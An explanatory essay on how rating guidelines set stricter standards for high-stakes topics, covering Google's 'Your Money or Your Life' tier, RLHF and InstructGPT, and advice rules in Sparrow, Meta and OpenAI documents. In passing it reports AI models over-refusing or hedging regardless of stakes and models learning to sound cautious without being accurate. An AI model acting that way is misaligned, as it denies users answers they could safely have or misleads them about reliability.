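# Stricter rating standards for high-stakes topics and what AI models learn from them

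## Rating guidelines, and why some topics get a stricter standard

Companies that run search engines and AI chatbots pay people to judge what their systems produce. These people are called raters, though research papers also call them labelers or annotators. Google has thousands of raters who help test its search results and AI answers, and OpenAI has a similar workforce of "AI trainers", as Schwartz reported in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026). Leaked documents that Cox described in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) show people reading ChatGPT users' prompts in order to improve OpenAI's models.

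Raters follow written instructions, called a rating guideline, on what counts as a good or bad result. Many guidelines hold some topics to a stricter standard than others. An answer about a drug dose, an eviction notice or a polling place has to be better supported than an answer about a film, because a mistake could hurt someone. The stakes of a question are the harm that a wrong or poor answer could cause. A tier is a group of topics that a guideline treats alike because their stakes are similar, and its quality bar is the minimum accuracy, sourcing and care that an answer in that tier must reach. The best-known tier is Google's "Your Money or Your Life", which covers web pages on subjects such as health and finance.

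Companies use ratings to measure their systems and, for language models, to train them. Through several steps, a sentence about medical answers in a rater's instructions can therefore change what a chatbot tells a patient.

### From a rating to a model

A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text. At this stage, it reproduces the patterns in its training text, including harmful ones. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard account of RLHF is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

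OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the work. They began by writing good answers, and the researchers trained the existing model GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. Then the contractors ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference comparisons, which are judgements of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which is higher for the sort of answer that raters preferred.

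Reinforcement learning came last. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. No rater labelled these answers, so at this stage the raters' judgement, and the guideline behind it, were present only in the reward model's scores. The method worked well enough to set a pattern for the industry. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

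Some later methods train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and others use a language model as the rater, as Coyne notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). When people do the rating, the AI company usually buys their comparisons from a vendor. In the typical contract that Lambert describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the company and vendor agree on detailed instructions covering many corner cases and priorities, and the data then arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. A smaller contract costs around $500,000.

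Two features of a comparison matter a great deal for tiers. First, as Lambert points out, the winning answer only has to beat the alternatives on the screen, so it may not be correct. If both answers to a question about blood thinners fall below the medical quality bar, the rater still picks one, and it goes into the data as the winner. Second, some interfaces let raters mark an answer as far better or only slightly better, but developers have commonly reduced this to a plain "A beats B" before training the reward model.

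### The guideline as an indirect specification

A specification is any statement of how an AI system should behave that someone uses to train or test the system. A rating guideline is a specification even though it is written for raters. If raters consistently prefer medical answers that admit uncertainty, and training works, the model will admit uncertainty in medical answers. Coyne calls the raters' role "extension", meaning that they extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. Ouyang and colleagues described their project similarly. They wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and selected raters partly for agreement with the researchers.

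But the specification is indirect. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) notes that in RLHF, developers use the written standard only to produce training labels, and the text is "not provided to the model". The model has to infer the standard from many examples, and whatever the raters do not express in their ratings is lost. Suppose a guideline requires a reliable source for any medical claim, and raters pick the answers with sources. If those answers also tend to be longer and more formal, the comparisons are equally consistent with a preference for length and formality.

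*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. A rater might want the answer to be accurate, to refer the user to a doctor, or to calm the user down. Each aim is reasonable but favours a different answer, and the rater's choice does not record which aim decided it.

Buyl and colleagues also measured how closely ratings follow principles in two public datasets of human comparisons. They had the model GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair was favoured by each of 21 written principles. Where at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other, the human raters had still chosen the other answer in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's dataset, and in 14% to 20% in one from Peking University. These figures are only a rough guide to rater error, because the raters had not worked from those 21 principles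 and GPT-4o may have misread them. Where principles conflicted, reward models that the researchers trained on the human labels ranked the principles much as the raters had, with 14% to 21% of pairs of principles in a different order. For language models trained against those reward models, the figure was 44% to 71%, no closer to the raters than before the training. However, the researchers tested the language models by asking them to choose between two answers, and the answers a model chooses may differ from those it writes, so the true loss could be smaller.

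Vague instructions make raters disagree more. Coyne cites the instruction to InstructGPT raters to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater cannot tell from this whether to apply company policy, a personal sense of harm or community standards. Different raters will choose differently, so the reward model learns from ratings based on a mixture of standards.

Some newer methods give the model the written guidelines themselves. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI puts the relevant safety policy in the prompt, has a model reason about it and answer, and then removes the policy from the prompt before training on the result, so that the model learns the policy's content as well as the behaviour. OpenAI then applies reinforcement learning, using a reward model that also has access to the policy. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its model Claude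 is "written primarily for Claude", and Claude uses it to generate training examples and rank possible answers. Anthropic later reported on its Alignment Science Blog its impression that teaching a model the principles behind good behaviour can work better than training on examples of it alone, and that doing both works best.

Access to the text brings trained behaviour closer to the written standard, but they still don't match completely. OpenAI's general specification, the Model Spec, was written mainly for human readers, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's released models do not fully follow it. Training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it, and never covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then answer unfamiliar questions wrongly.

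### Why the bar rises with the stakes

A small calculation shows why a guideline would have tiers at all. Suppose a right answer brings the user a benefit B, a wrong one does harm H, and no answer brings nothing either way. If the chance of error is p, the expected value of answering is (1 − p) × B − p × H. This is above zero only when

p < B / (B + H).

When B = 1 and H = 1, answering is worthwhile if the chance of error is below 50%. The limit falls to 10% when H = 9 and to 5% when H = 19. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is therefore worth giving to a question about a film, but not when an error would do 19 times as much harm as a right answer would do good.

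Doctors have reasoned this way for half a century. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea of a treatment threshold in medicine to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. The formula in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, 1 / (1 + B/H), is another form of the same formula and gives the probability of disease above which treatment is worthwhile. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before giving toxic chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

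Both cases are matters of life and death, but they call for opposite thresholds. The threshold depends on the ratio of harm (H) to benefit (B), and the subject is only a rough guide to that ratio. Leaving a question unanswered can also harm the user. Someone whose child has just swallowed bleach is in the highest tier of any guideline, but a refusal would serve them badly. If the harm from not answering is C, the limit on the chance of error becomes (B + C) / (B + H). With B = 1, H = 19 and C = 3, the limit rises from 5% to 20%.

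The same arithmetic appears in the design of AI tests and rewards. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, consider a model that earns 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of λ for an error. Its best policy is to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds λ / (1 + λ), which is 95% for λ = 19. Most tests of language models set no such penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) surveys ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining. In the formula, this means H = 0 and an error limit of 100%, so a model under such a test should always guess.

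Ideally, the penalty for each mistake would equal the harm it does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Guideline writers can instead sort topics into a few tiers and set a standard for each. The drawback is that the bleach question and a question about the history of aspirin may fall in the same tier.

### Three rules that go by the name of tiering

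People use "tiering" for three different rules, and a medical question can fall under all of them. Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. One answer gives a slightly wrong figure, while the other gives no figure and sends the user to a pharmacist.

Under a higher quality bar, a slightly inaccurate figure can make an answer on a high-stakes topic unacceptable. The same inaccuracy might pass in an answer about a film's running time. Google's "Your Money or Your Life" category applies this kind of higher bar.

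Raters commonly judge answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and when these conflict, the rating depends on which takes priority. The instructions for InstructGPT raters let a much more helpful answer beat a slightly more truthful or harmless one, except in high-stakes domains. Under a rule like that, the answer with the figure might win on an everyday subject but lose on this one.

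A severity penalty sets how much a wrong figure lowers the rating. Severity depends on the error and stakes depend on the question, so a dose that is 2% too high and one that is ten times too high differ in severity even though the topic is the same. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes such a rule for breaches of safety policy in the training of OpenAI's GPT-5. Two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and the other for compliance with the policy, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A very helpful answer (0.9) with a borderline violation (0.5) gets 0.45, while an answer with a severe violation (0) gets 0, however helpful it is.

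The distinction matters in practice because preference comparisons capture some of these rules better than others. A change in priorities directly affects which answer wins. A minimum quality standard doesn't affect the result when both answers meet it or both fall short, and the size of a penalty is lost when the data records only which answer won.

### What the trained model may end up doing

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of error on each of two questions, one about a film and one about a drug dose, and the tolerable chance is 50% for the film and 5% for the dose. A stricter standard for medicine can have four results.

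The model may answer the film question but, for the dose, look up the figure, say that it does not know, or decline to give a number. This greater care when the stakes are higher is carry-over, and it is roughly what the guideline was meant to produce. He et al. trained a small model to do something similar when the prompt stated the required accuracy. As the requirement rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. It also had the advantage of a number in the prompt, whereas a model trained under a tiered guideline usually has to work out the stakes from the question.

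A model may be uniformly cautious, hedging or refusing at much the same rate whatever the stakes. Users then miss out on answers they could safely have had. Ouyang and colleagues listed long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's faults. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even though the stated confidence threshold was only 10%.

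A model may answer both high-stakes and ordinary questions with too little care. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested a range of models under rising penalties for error. The models kept answering almost every question, even when the penalty was so high that the best policy was to abstain on most of them.

The model may instead state the same unreliable dose as before and add that the user should consult a doctor, which changes only the tone. Ratings can lead to this if raters reward answers for sounding careful, which is easier to judge than accuracy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in rating data, and proposes fact-checking and expert raters to counter it.

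A test that uses only medical questions cannot distinguish carry-over from uniform caution, because the model declines to give the dose in both cases. Distinguishing them requires the film question. Detecting a change that affects only tone requires someone to check whether the figure is right.

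## Google's "Your Money or Your Life" standard for web pages

The most detailed public example of a tier comes from Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the manual for the people who rate the company's search results. The latest edition is 182 pages long and dated 11 September 2025. It was still current in October 2026, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). Google put the number of raters at about 16,000 in 2023, all working for outside vendors.

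Google's raters give two main ratings. Needs Met measures how well a result serves the person who searched, and Page Quality measures how well a page achieves its purpose. The Page Quality scale runs through Lowest, Low, Medium, High and Highest, with a half-step between adjacent levels. An excellent page that answers the wrong question can score High on Page Quality and still fail on Needs Met. The category for high-stakes topics, "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL), is part of the Page Quality rules.

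### What puts a topic in the tier

Google defines "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics as those with a high risk of harm, because content about them could significantly affect people's health, financial stability or safety, or the welfare of society. Google counts harm to the reader, to other people the reader affects, and to groups or whole societies. Bad advice about children's medicine therefore qualifies, even though it harms the child rather than the adult who reads it.

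A topic can enter the tier for either of two reasons. Some topics are harmful or dangerous in themselves, such as self-harm, crime and violent extremism. Others could cause significant harm if information about them is even mildly inaccurate. Google's examples include the symptoms of a heart attack, how to invest money, what to do in an earthquake, who can vote, and the requirements for a driving licence.

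These two reasons lead to different requirements for a page. Accuracy improves a page about heart attacks, but it makes a guide to committing a violent act worse. Google handles dangerous content with a separate check at the start of the task. If a page has a harmful purpose, encourages harm or misleads people in a harmful way, the rater marks it Lowest without weighing its merits. The stricter requirements for accuracy and expertise therefore matter mostly for topics where the harm comes from mistakes.

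To decide whether a topic qualifies, raters consider four kinds of harm:

- **Health or Safety** covers mental, physical and emotional health, and every form of safety, including safety online.
- **Financial Security** covers damage to people's ability to support themselves and their families.
- **Government, Civics & Society** covers harm to groups of people, issues of public interest, trust in public institutions, and information about elections and voting.
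- **Other** covers anything else that could hurt people or the welfare of society.

A harmful page does not make its topic YMYL. If a page about pencils infected visitors' computers with a virus, raters would mark it Lowest, but pencils would still be an ordinary topic. Google tells raters that "many or most topics" are not YMYL.

### From tsunami routes to music awards

Google describes YMYL as a spectrum and gives raters a table of examples in three columns. The table below includes Google's examples but not its explanations.

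| Type of content | Clear YMYL topic | May be a YMYL topic | Unlikely to be a YMYL topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Evacuation routes for a tsunami | Weather forecast | Music award winners |
| Advice | When to go to the emergency room | How often to replace a toothbrush | How often to wash jeans |
| Personal opinion | Why a racial group is inferior | Why an exercise is inferior | Why a rock band is inferior |
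| News | Ongoing violence | A car accident | A local high school basketball game |
| Social media | A Tide Pod challenge post | A hot sauce challenge | A music video |
| Shopping and reviews | Buying prescription drugs | Review of a type of car | Buying pencils |

The three entries in the top row are all plain factual information that a page could get wrong, and they differ only in the consequences of an error. A wrong evacuation route could send people towards the wave, while a wrong award winner would hurt nobody. Google puts the weather forecast in between because a slightly inaccurate forecast does no harm "in most situations". But one person may use the forecast to plan a picnic and another to take a small boat out to sea, and both uses fall in the same tier because the tiers are based on topic.

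The advice row shows that subject alone does not determine whether a topic is YMYL. Emergency rooms and toothbrushes both concern health, but slightly imperfect advice about toothbrushes is unlikely to injure anyone. By the same reasoning, the earlier question about a child swallowing bleach is clearly YMYL, and the one about the history of aspirin probably is not.

In the news row, Google considers future harm. Small errors in a report about a car accident are unlikely to cause more injuries, even if the accident was terrible. But people near ongoing violence need accurate reports to stay safe, and citizens may base political decisions on those reports. The social media row applies the same reasoning to dares. The Tide Pod challenge, in which people bit into capsules of laundry detergent, caused deaths, whereas eating hot sauce mostly causes discomfort.

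Harm to society is much harder to delimit. Elsewhere in the manual, Google classes the Flat Earth Society's homepage as YMYL on the grounds that denying the shape of the earth undermines trust in scientific institutions such as NOAA, the US agency that issues alerts about dangerous weather. Yet Google lists weather forecasts themselves only as a topic that "may be" YMYL. A rater who followed such a long chain of consequences could put almost any false claim about science in the top tier.

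In doubtful cases, Google considers a topic likely to be YMYL if a careful person would turn to experts or highly trusted sources to avoid harm, and if even minor inaccuracies could cause harm. A topic that most people would be content to ask their friends about casually is likely not YMYL.

The two questions work well for clear cases. A careful person wouldn't rely on a friend's hunch about a tsunami route but wouldn't need an expert to wash jeans. Cars are harder to classify. A careful buyer might read expert reviews, since a car is expensive and a dangerous one can kill, but many people ask friends and family, which is Google's reason for placing car reviews in the middle column. Many people also take stock tips from friends, yet Google lists investing among the topics where errors do harm. The answers can conflict because one question is about the harm an error could do and the other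 is about what people usually do, and people sometimes rely on casual advice even when a mistake could ruin them.

Both questions are rough ways to estimate the harm from a wrong answer, but they don't cover the benefit of a right answer or the harm of giving none. Search raters can mostly ignore those two factors because a search engine can replace a bad page about poisoning with a better one. A chatbot has to decide whether to answer, so a tier borrowed from search would omit factors that matter to that decision.

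### What the higher standard changes

Google's raters score YMYL pages on the same scale as ordinary pages, with no set deduction for high stakes, but a YMYL page needs higher quality to count as adequate. This higher standard applies to several of the checks a rater makes.

Even mild inaccuracies on an informational page are evidence for a Low rating, including when the topic is low-stakes. A YMYL page must also agree with well-established expert consensus, and it gets the Lowest rating if it contains a harmful inaccuracy. Google gives a false election date as an example of harmfully misleading information, but considers a wrong figure for a celebrity's height too trivial to qualify. Either error could be a single wrong digit, so the size of an error is a poor guide to the rating a page deserves.

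Raters also judge a website's reputation differently for YMYL topics. For an ordinary topic, they can treat popularity, user engagement and user reviews as evidence that a website is good. For a YMYL topic like health, popularity doesn't count, and raters must look for the opinion of experts, such as a recommendation from a professional society.

Raters also check who is responsible for the page. An email address or a social media link may be enough for a personal website on an ordinary topic, but a YMYL page with no information about its owner or author gets the Lowest rating. Google's example is a page about dry socket, a dental condition. Google lists no medical errors on the page, but its anonymity is enough for the Lowest rating.

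Most of these checks help assess what Google calls E-E-A-T, which stands for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Experience means first-hand familiarity with the topic, expertise means knowledge or skill, and authoritativeness means being a go-to source, as a government passport office is for passport renewals. Trust means how accurate, honest, safe and reliable the page is. Google treats trust as central, and the other three only support a judgement about it. A financial scam has low E-E-A-T even if the scammer is highly experienced, because the page is untrustworthy.

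If a page lacks the level of E-E-A-T its purpose requires, raters should rate it Low, regardless of the website's type or good reputation. The manual sets this level as a minimum, so good writing cannot make up for missing expertise.

### One fault on a cat video and two flu pages

Weak expertise is a convenient fault to follow through the manual, because Google gives worked examples of it at different stakes.

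"An Engineer's Guide to Cats" is a humorous video in which two engineers show how to care for cats. They have no formal expertise, but they have owned cats for a long time. Google rates the video High and explains that experience is enough for this kind of humorous video.

Google gives a Low rating to a page about how long the flu lasts because nothing suggests that the author has medical expertise. It lists no other fault, such as a factual error. Google notes that flu puts many people in hospital every year and kills some of them, and that a lack of expertise on a medical YMYL topic is enough for a Low rating. A page of superficial advice on choosing shares gets the same rating for the same reason.

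An article on how to cure stomach flu fares worse still. The writing is poor, the advice departs from standard medical guidance, and the author clearly has no medical training. Google rates it Lowest, under a rule that a highly inexpert YMYL page is untrustworthy. (Google's note justifies the high stakes by citing hospitalisations and deaths from "the flu", although stomach flu is a different illness from influenza. A mild medical inaccuracy got past the authors of the standard.)

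These examples differ in more than their stakes. The video is meant to amuse and the flu pages to inform, and the stomach-flu article has several faults. Google also marks down low-stakes pages for lack of expertise. An article of tips on dressing for the office gets a Low or slightly worse rating partly because its author shows neither expertise nor first-hand experience. But that article also contains filler and is completely unedited, whereas the page on how long flu lasts is rated Low only because it lacks expertise.

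A page with too little expertise for its topic is rated Low or worse, and the topic determines how much expertise is enough. For a cookie recipe, a blogger's record of repeated experiments can be enough for the Highest rating. Pages on high-stakes topics can also rate well. Google gives Highest to a page about seasonal flu on an authoritative medical website, so pages on a single illness can fall anywhere on the scale.

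### When a patient knows enough

Google allows pages that share first-hand experience of a YMYL topic to have high E-E-A-T without an expert author, if they are trustworthy, safe and consistent with expert consensus. It makes this exception because much of what ill people look for is not written by doctors.

The manual separates personal experience from expert advice for each topic. People who have been through late pregnancy can recommend ways to arrange pillows, but experts should say which sleep medicines are safe. Patients can describe how they are coping with treatment for liver cancer, while experts should explain the treatment options. A non-expert can make a funny video about the misery of tax forms but should not tell viewers how to fill them in. A citizen can explain why local elections matter, but an expert source should explain who may vote and how to register.

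Google's distinction between sharing experience and giving medical advice is sound but hard to apply. Its list reserves information about life expectancy under different liver cancer treatments for experts. Yet it gives the Highest rating to a question-and-answer page on how long most cancer patients live, where non-experts describe how long their relatives survived after diagnosis. Google justifies the rating by saying the page focuses on experience rather than medical advice. Someone who arrives from a search may still read the replies as a forecast, especially since the question is about most patients.

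In one of Google's voting examples, a personal post about becoming a citizen and voting for the first time can be rated Highest quality. If the same post gives the wrong date or place for voting, it loses the exception and should be rated Lowest, even if the mistake was careless, because readers could miss their chance to vote. The topic determines the tier, but raters still have to distinguish sentences that tell a story from those that state a fact someone will act on.

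The exception has no obvious counterpart for a chatbot, which has no personal experience of having cancer or voting. It can repeat or summarise what patients report, but it then has to make clear whose experience it is describing.

### From a list of subjects to a test of harm

Earlier editions of Google's guidelines defined the tier mainly by a list of subjects, including news, finance, shopping, and health and safety. In the edition of 28 July 2022, Google refocused the definition on topics that need "a high level of accuracy to prevent significant harm" and added the table of examples, according to the change log reproduced in Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters guidelines updated today*.

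When shopping was a listed YMYL subject, it covered both pencils and prescription drugs. Under the harm test, the drugs are clearly YMYL and the pencils are not. The harm test is less simple for raters, because judging how much damage a bad product page could do is harder than seeing that a page sells something.

Later editions adjusted the standard. In December 2022 Google added experience to what had been E-A-T, as Rijo recounts, and in early 2024 it made significant factual inaccuracies a mark of an untrustworthy page. The January 2025 edition concentrated on spam and mass-produced AI content. A page on any topic can now get the Lowest rating if nearly all its main content is AI-generated with little effort, originality or added value, though using AI does not by itself determine the rating. However, one of Google's examples is an AI-written article about cancer that opens with a language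 model's disclaimer about its knowledge cutoff, and Google calls such a page especially concerning because the topic is YMYL.

In September 2025, Google revised the definition again, expanding "YMYL Society" into "Government, Civics & Society" and explicitly naming election and voting information. The practical change was probably small. A table elsewhere in the edition still lists "How to vote" under the old label, which suggests that raters already treated voting instructions as high-stakes. Google described the revision as a minor update with small clarifications, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

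### What Google does with the ratings

Google says it uses ratings to measure how well its search engine is working, and to improve it with examples of helpful and unhelpful results. It tells raters that no single rating, such as a Lowest for a clinic's page, can directly affect how a page, website or result appears in search, and that people could never rate every page on the web.

Google often uses side-by-side tests to measure the effect of a proposed change to its search engine. Google explains that raters see one set of results from the current search engine and another from a version with the change, then judge how helpful the pages in each set are. Rijo reports that Google ran 124,942 of these tests in 2023. Together with 719,326 search quality tests and 16,871 experiments on live traffic, they led to 4,781 changes to the search engine.

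Google also condenses ratings into a single score, called information satisfaction, which runs from 0 to 100. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, described the calculation to a US federal court in October 2023. Google combines the ratings of individual results into a score for each query, then combines the scores for a sample of queries. Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by about half a point.

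If every query carries the same weight in that total, the tier has a limited effect on it. When the score for one query in a sample of 1,000 falls from 80 to 20, the average drops by 0.06 points, whether the query was about chest pain or a film. The stricter standard makes raters more likely to notice bad chest-pain results, but Google would have to weight queries by their stakes, or report the high-stakes ones separately, to make those results count for more.

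Rijo notes that, according to court records, Google's ranking systems learn partly from ratings, which makes search more like the training of language models. This is compatible with Google's statement, in a post announcing a revision of the guidelines, that ratings "don't directly influence ranking" (Google, 2023). That assurance is narrower than it may sound, because a large number of ratings can still change the system that ranks every page, and the clinic's page may then rise or fall along with others like it.

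In May 2026 John Mueller of Google told website owners on the social network Bluesky that the guidelines are insightful but "not a guide for search ranking", as reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). The manual describes the results Google wants, and the ranking system has to approximate them using signals it can compute. It may therefore rank pages highly when they only look expert, just as a reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores.

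Google nevertheless encourages website owners to learn what raters look for. In October 2026, it expanded its advice page for owners to explain that raters judge a page's main content by its effort, originality, skill and accuracy (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA*). The entry on accuracy specifically mentions YMYL topics. Owners who follow the advice may change their pages to suit the standard before any rater sees them.

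### AI Overviews

Search Engine Land reported that the September 2025 edition of the guidelines added examples of how to rate AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. Google's change log lists only "additional examples for clarity".

The YMYL standard does not fit AI Overviews well because Google wrote it for web pages. The manual has general rules for result blocks that show an answer directly, such as the calories in a banana. If most users would not click through, the rater bases the Needs Met rating only on the text in the block. Any Page Quality rating applies to the linked page. If raters treat AI Overviews the same way, the detailed rules about expertise and stakes apply to the linked pages but not to the AI-written answer.

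Accuracy would still count, because raters must check that a specific fact is correct, and that expert consensus supports it where such consensus exists, before giving it the top Needs Met rating, Fully Meets. But that check applies equally to a banana's calories and a drug dose, and most queries cannot have a Fully Meets result. The manual's introduction calls for medical search results to be authoritative and trustworthy, without limiting this to web pages. Google also attaches separate instructions to many rating tasks and tells raters always to follow them, so a task that covers AI answers can have its own rule for high-stakes topics.

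## Stakes rules in instructions for rating language models

Google's checks on who wrote a page are little help in rating a chatbot's answer, which has no author whose qualifications a rater could look up. Companies that rate AI answers have instead written rules about what an answer may contain and which of two answers raters should prefer. OpenAI wrote an early rule of this kind in 2022 for evaluating InstructGPT.

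### InstructGPT's exception for high-stakes domains

OpenAI asked its raters to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the task. A truthful answer is accurate and does not mislead. A harmless answer does no physical, psychological or social harm, and OpenAI counted bad real-world advice as a harm. For most tasks, raters were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.

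Raters were to reverse that order and choose the more helpful answer when three conditions all held:

1. The answer is much more helpful than the other one.
2. It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task does not seem to be in a "high stakes domain", such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Suppose a user asks what to pack for a week's walking in Scotland in May. One answer gives a full list of clothing, food and equipment but contains a small mistake about the usual rainfall. The other has no mistakes but lists only waterproofs, warm layers and good boots. The full list is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, and packing is an everyday subject, so the full list gets the higher rating.

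A user might ask whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood pressure drug. One answer explains how the two interact, describes the warning signs and suggests what to ask a doctor, but makes a small mistake about how common the problem is. The other correctly says that the drugs can interact and refers the user to a pharmacist. The first two conditions hold, as they did for the packing lists, but the third does not, so the shorter answer gets the higher rating.

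Under a strict reading of the third condition, no amount of extra help makes up for a slight loss of truthfulness once a task is in a high-stakes domain. The threshold formula p < B / (B + H), by contrast, counts the benefit B at every level of stakes. A detailed answer might contain a small, almost harmless error about how common an interaction is, while the rest of its explanation could persuade the user not to take the tablets that night. The third condition still favours a less detailed answer without the error.

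OpenAI also told raters what to do when answers were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. Raters were to decide which answer was more likely to harm the people most affected by the task, and rank that one lower. A packing list that says stream water is always safe to drink would rank below one that gets the name of a boot wrong, even though packing is not in a high-stakes domain. The same page of instructions therefore contains both a tier based on topic and a test based on likely harm.

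In borderline cases, raters were supposed to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Many people with a question about ibuprofen would prefer the full explanation, so this advice can conflict with the high-stakes exception.

### Why the exception did not shape the training data

OpenAI used this stricter order of priorities only in its final evaluations. When raters labelled the training data, it had them put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model was therefore trained on comparisons in which raters could prefer the fuller answer about ibuprofen, so the high-stakes exception cannot explain any caution in InstructGPT's answers to medical questions.

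The exception probably also affected few of the evaluations. Raters marked only 3.9% of the test prompts as requests for advice. That figure is a rough guide, because some high-stakes tasks, such as writing a letter to support a loan application, are not requests for advice. But an average over all the prompts would barely show whether raters had applied the exception.

Ouyang and colleagues said they were still looking for ways to train the model to sometimes put truthfulness and harmlessness first, particularly by refusing some instructions. They thought that what a model refuses should be adjustable when someone uses it, because applications differ in their level of risk. Ratings cannot easily provide that, because they build one policy into the model.

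The other difficulty was that a model might over-generalise and refuse innocuous instructions. If raters always preferred the short, cautious answer to questions about drugs, for instance, the model might start giving vague answers about packing too. Ouyang and colleagues raised this risk but did not test it.

### Restrictions on advice

Other developers kept roughly the same list of subjects but changed what raters had to check. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote 23 rules for its experimental chatbot Sparrow, and raters checked Sparrow's answers against individual rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules. One barred medical advice, except for suggesting that the user see a doctor or seek other help. Sparrow could state general facts about legal matters but not give specific legal advice,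 and its financial advice had to stay very general.

If the small mistake in the full ibuprofen explanation were corrected, an InstructGPT evaluator could choose it over the short answer, because it would be just as truthful and more helpful. A rater applying Sparrow's medical rule would probably fail it, even though it would be accurate. The ban is easier to apply, since recognising advice takes no knowledge of pharmacology, but it rejects good answers along with bad ones.

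*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta guidelines that left more room for an answer. They made "unqualified advice" on subjects such as medicine, law and finance one of three risk categories for safety raters. A good answer would address any immediate danger, explain the risks, and then add further information if possible. The subject determines whether a question falls into this category, but the rater still has to judge whether anyone is in immediate danger.

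Leaked instructions for Meta's contractors, reported by Business Insider, also use the word "tier", but to sort prompts by how objectionable or sensitive they are. Contractors were to reject "tier one" prompts and proceed carefully with "tier two" prompts. These tiers determine whether to work on a prompt, so a contractor would need another rule to decide how accurate an answer about ibuprofen must be.

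Another internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Jeff Horwitz reported on it for Reuters in August 2025. The standards barred definitive legal, health or financial advice in wording such as "I recommend". But they allowed a chatbot to tell someone that advanced colon cancer is typically treated with healing crystals, on the grounds that no policy required information to be accurate.

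Meta's standards described what was acceptable rather than what the company would prefer, and other instructions may have rewarded accuracy. But a rater who applied only these standards would reject a sound recommendation and pass a dangerous falsehood. Training a model on such ratings would reward changes in phrasing but not factual accuracy.

### Two kinds of stakes rule in OpenAI's Model Spec

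OpenAI has published several editions of its Model Spec since May 2024. The edition of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) includes both a topic tier and rules that depend on the harm in a particular case.

The topic tier covered "sensitive or important topics", such as law, medicine and finance. On these topics, the model was expected to give information but leave definitive advice to a licensed professional. It also had to include a short disclaimer, a suggestion to seek qualified help, or both.

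OpenAI illustrated the rule with a user who gets dizzy on standing up. The approved answer explains that this typically comes from a sudden drop in blood pressure, lists common causes and describes when to see a doctor. The rejected answer, "You have orthostatic hypotension", names the same condition but states it as a definite diagnosis, with less explanation.

A disclaimer alone was not enough in OpenAI's example of a user asking whether to buy shares in a fictional company called Acme. One answer, which OpenAI classed as a violation, says that the model is not a licensed adviser and that the choice depends on the user's goals, timeline and tolerance for risk. The approved answer also declines to give direct financial advice, so raters who checked only for a disclaimer would pass both. But the approved answer adds that broad index funds suit most people better than individual shares, and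 it offers to set out the case for and against Acme.

Developers, but not ordinary users, could override this rule, so a company building a tool for hospital doctors could turn it off. Ouyang and colleagues had wanted something similar in 2022, a level of caution that can vary with the application.

Under the rule on expressing uncertainty, the model had to say it was unsure whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. This depended on how unsure the model was and on what could happen if the user relied on a wrong answer, from embarrassment to serious physical harm. High-stakes situations required "heightened caution and more explicit expressions of uncertainty".

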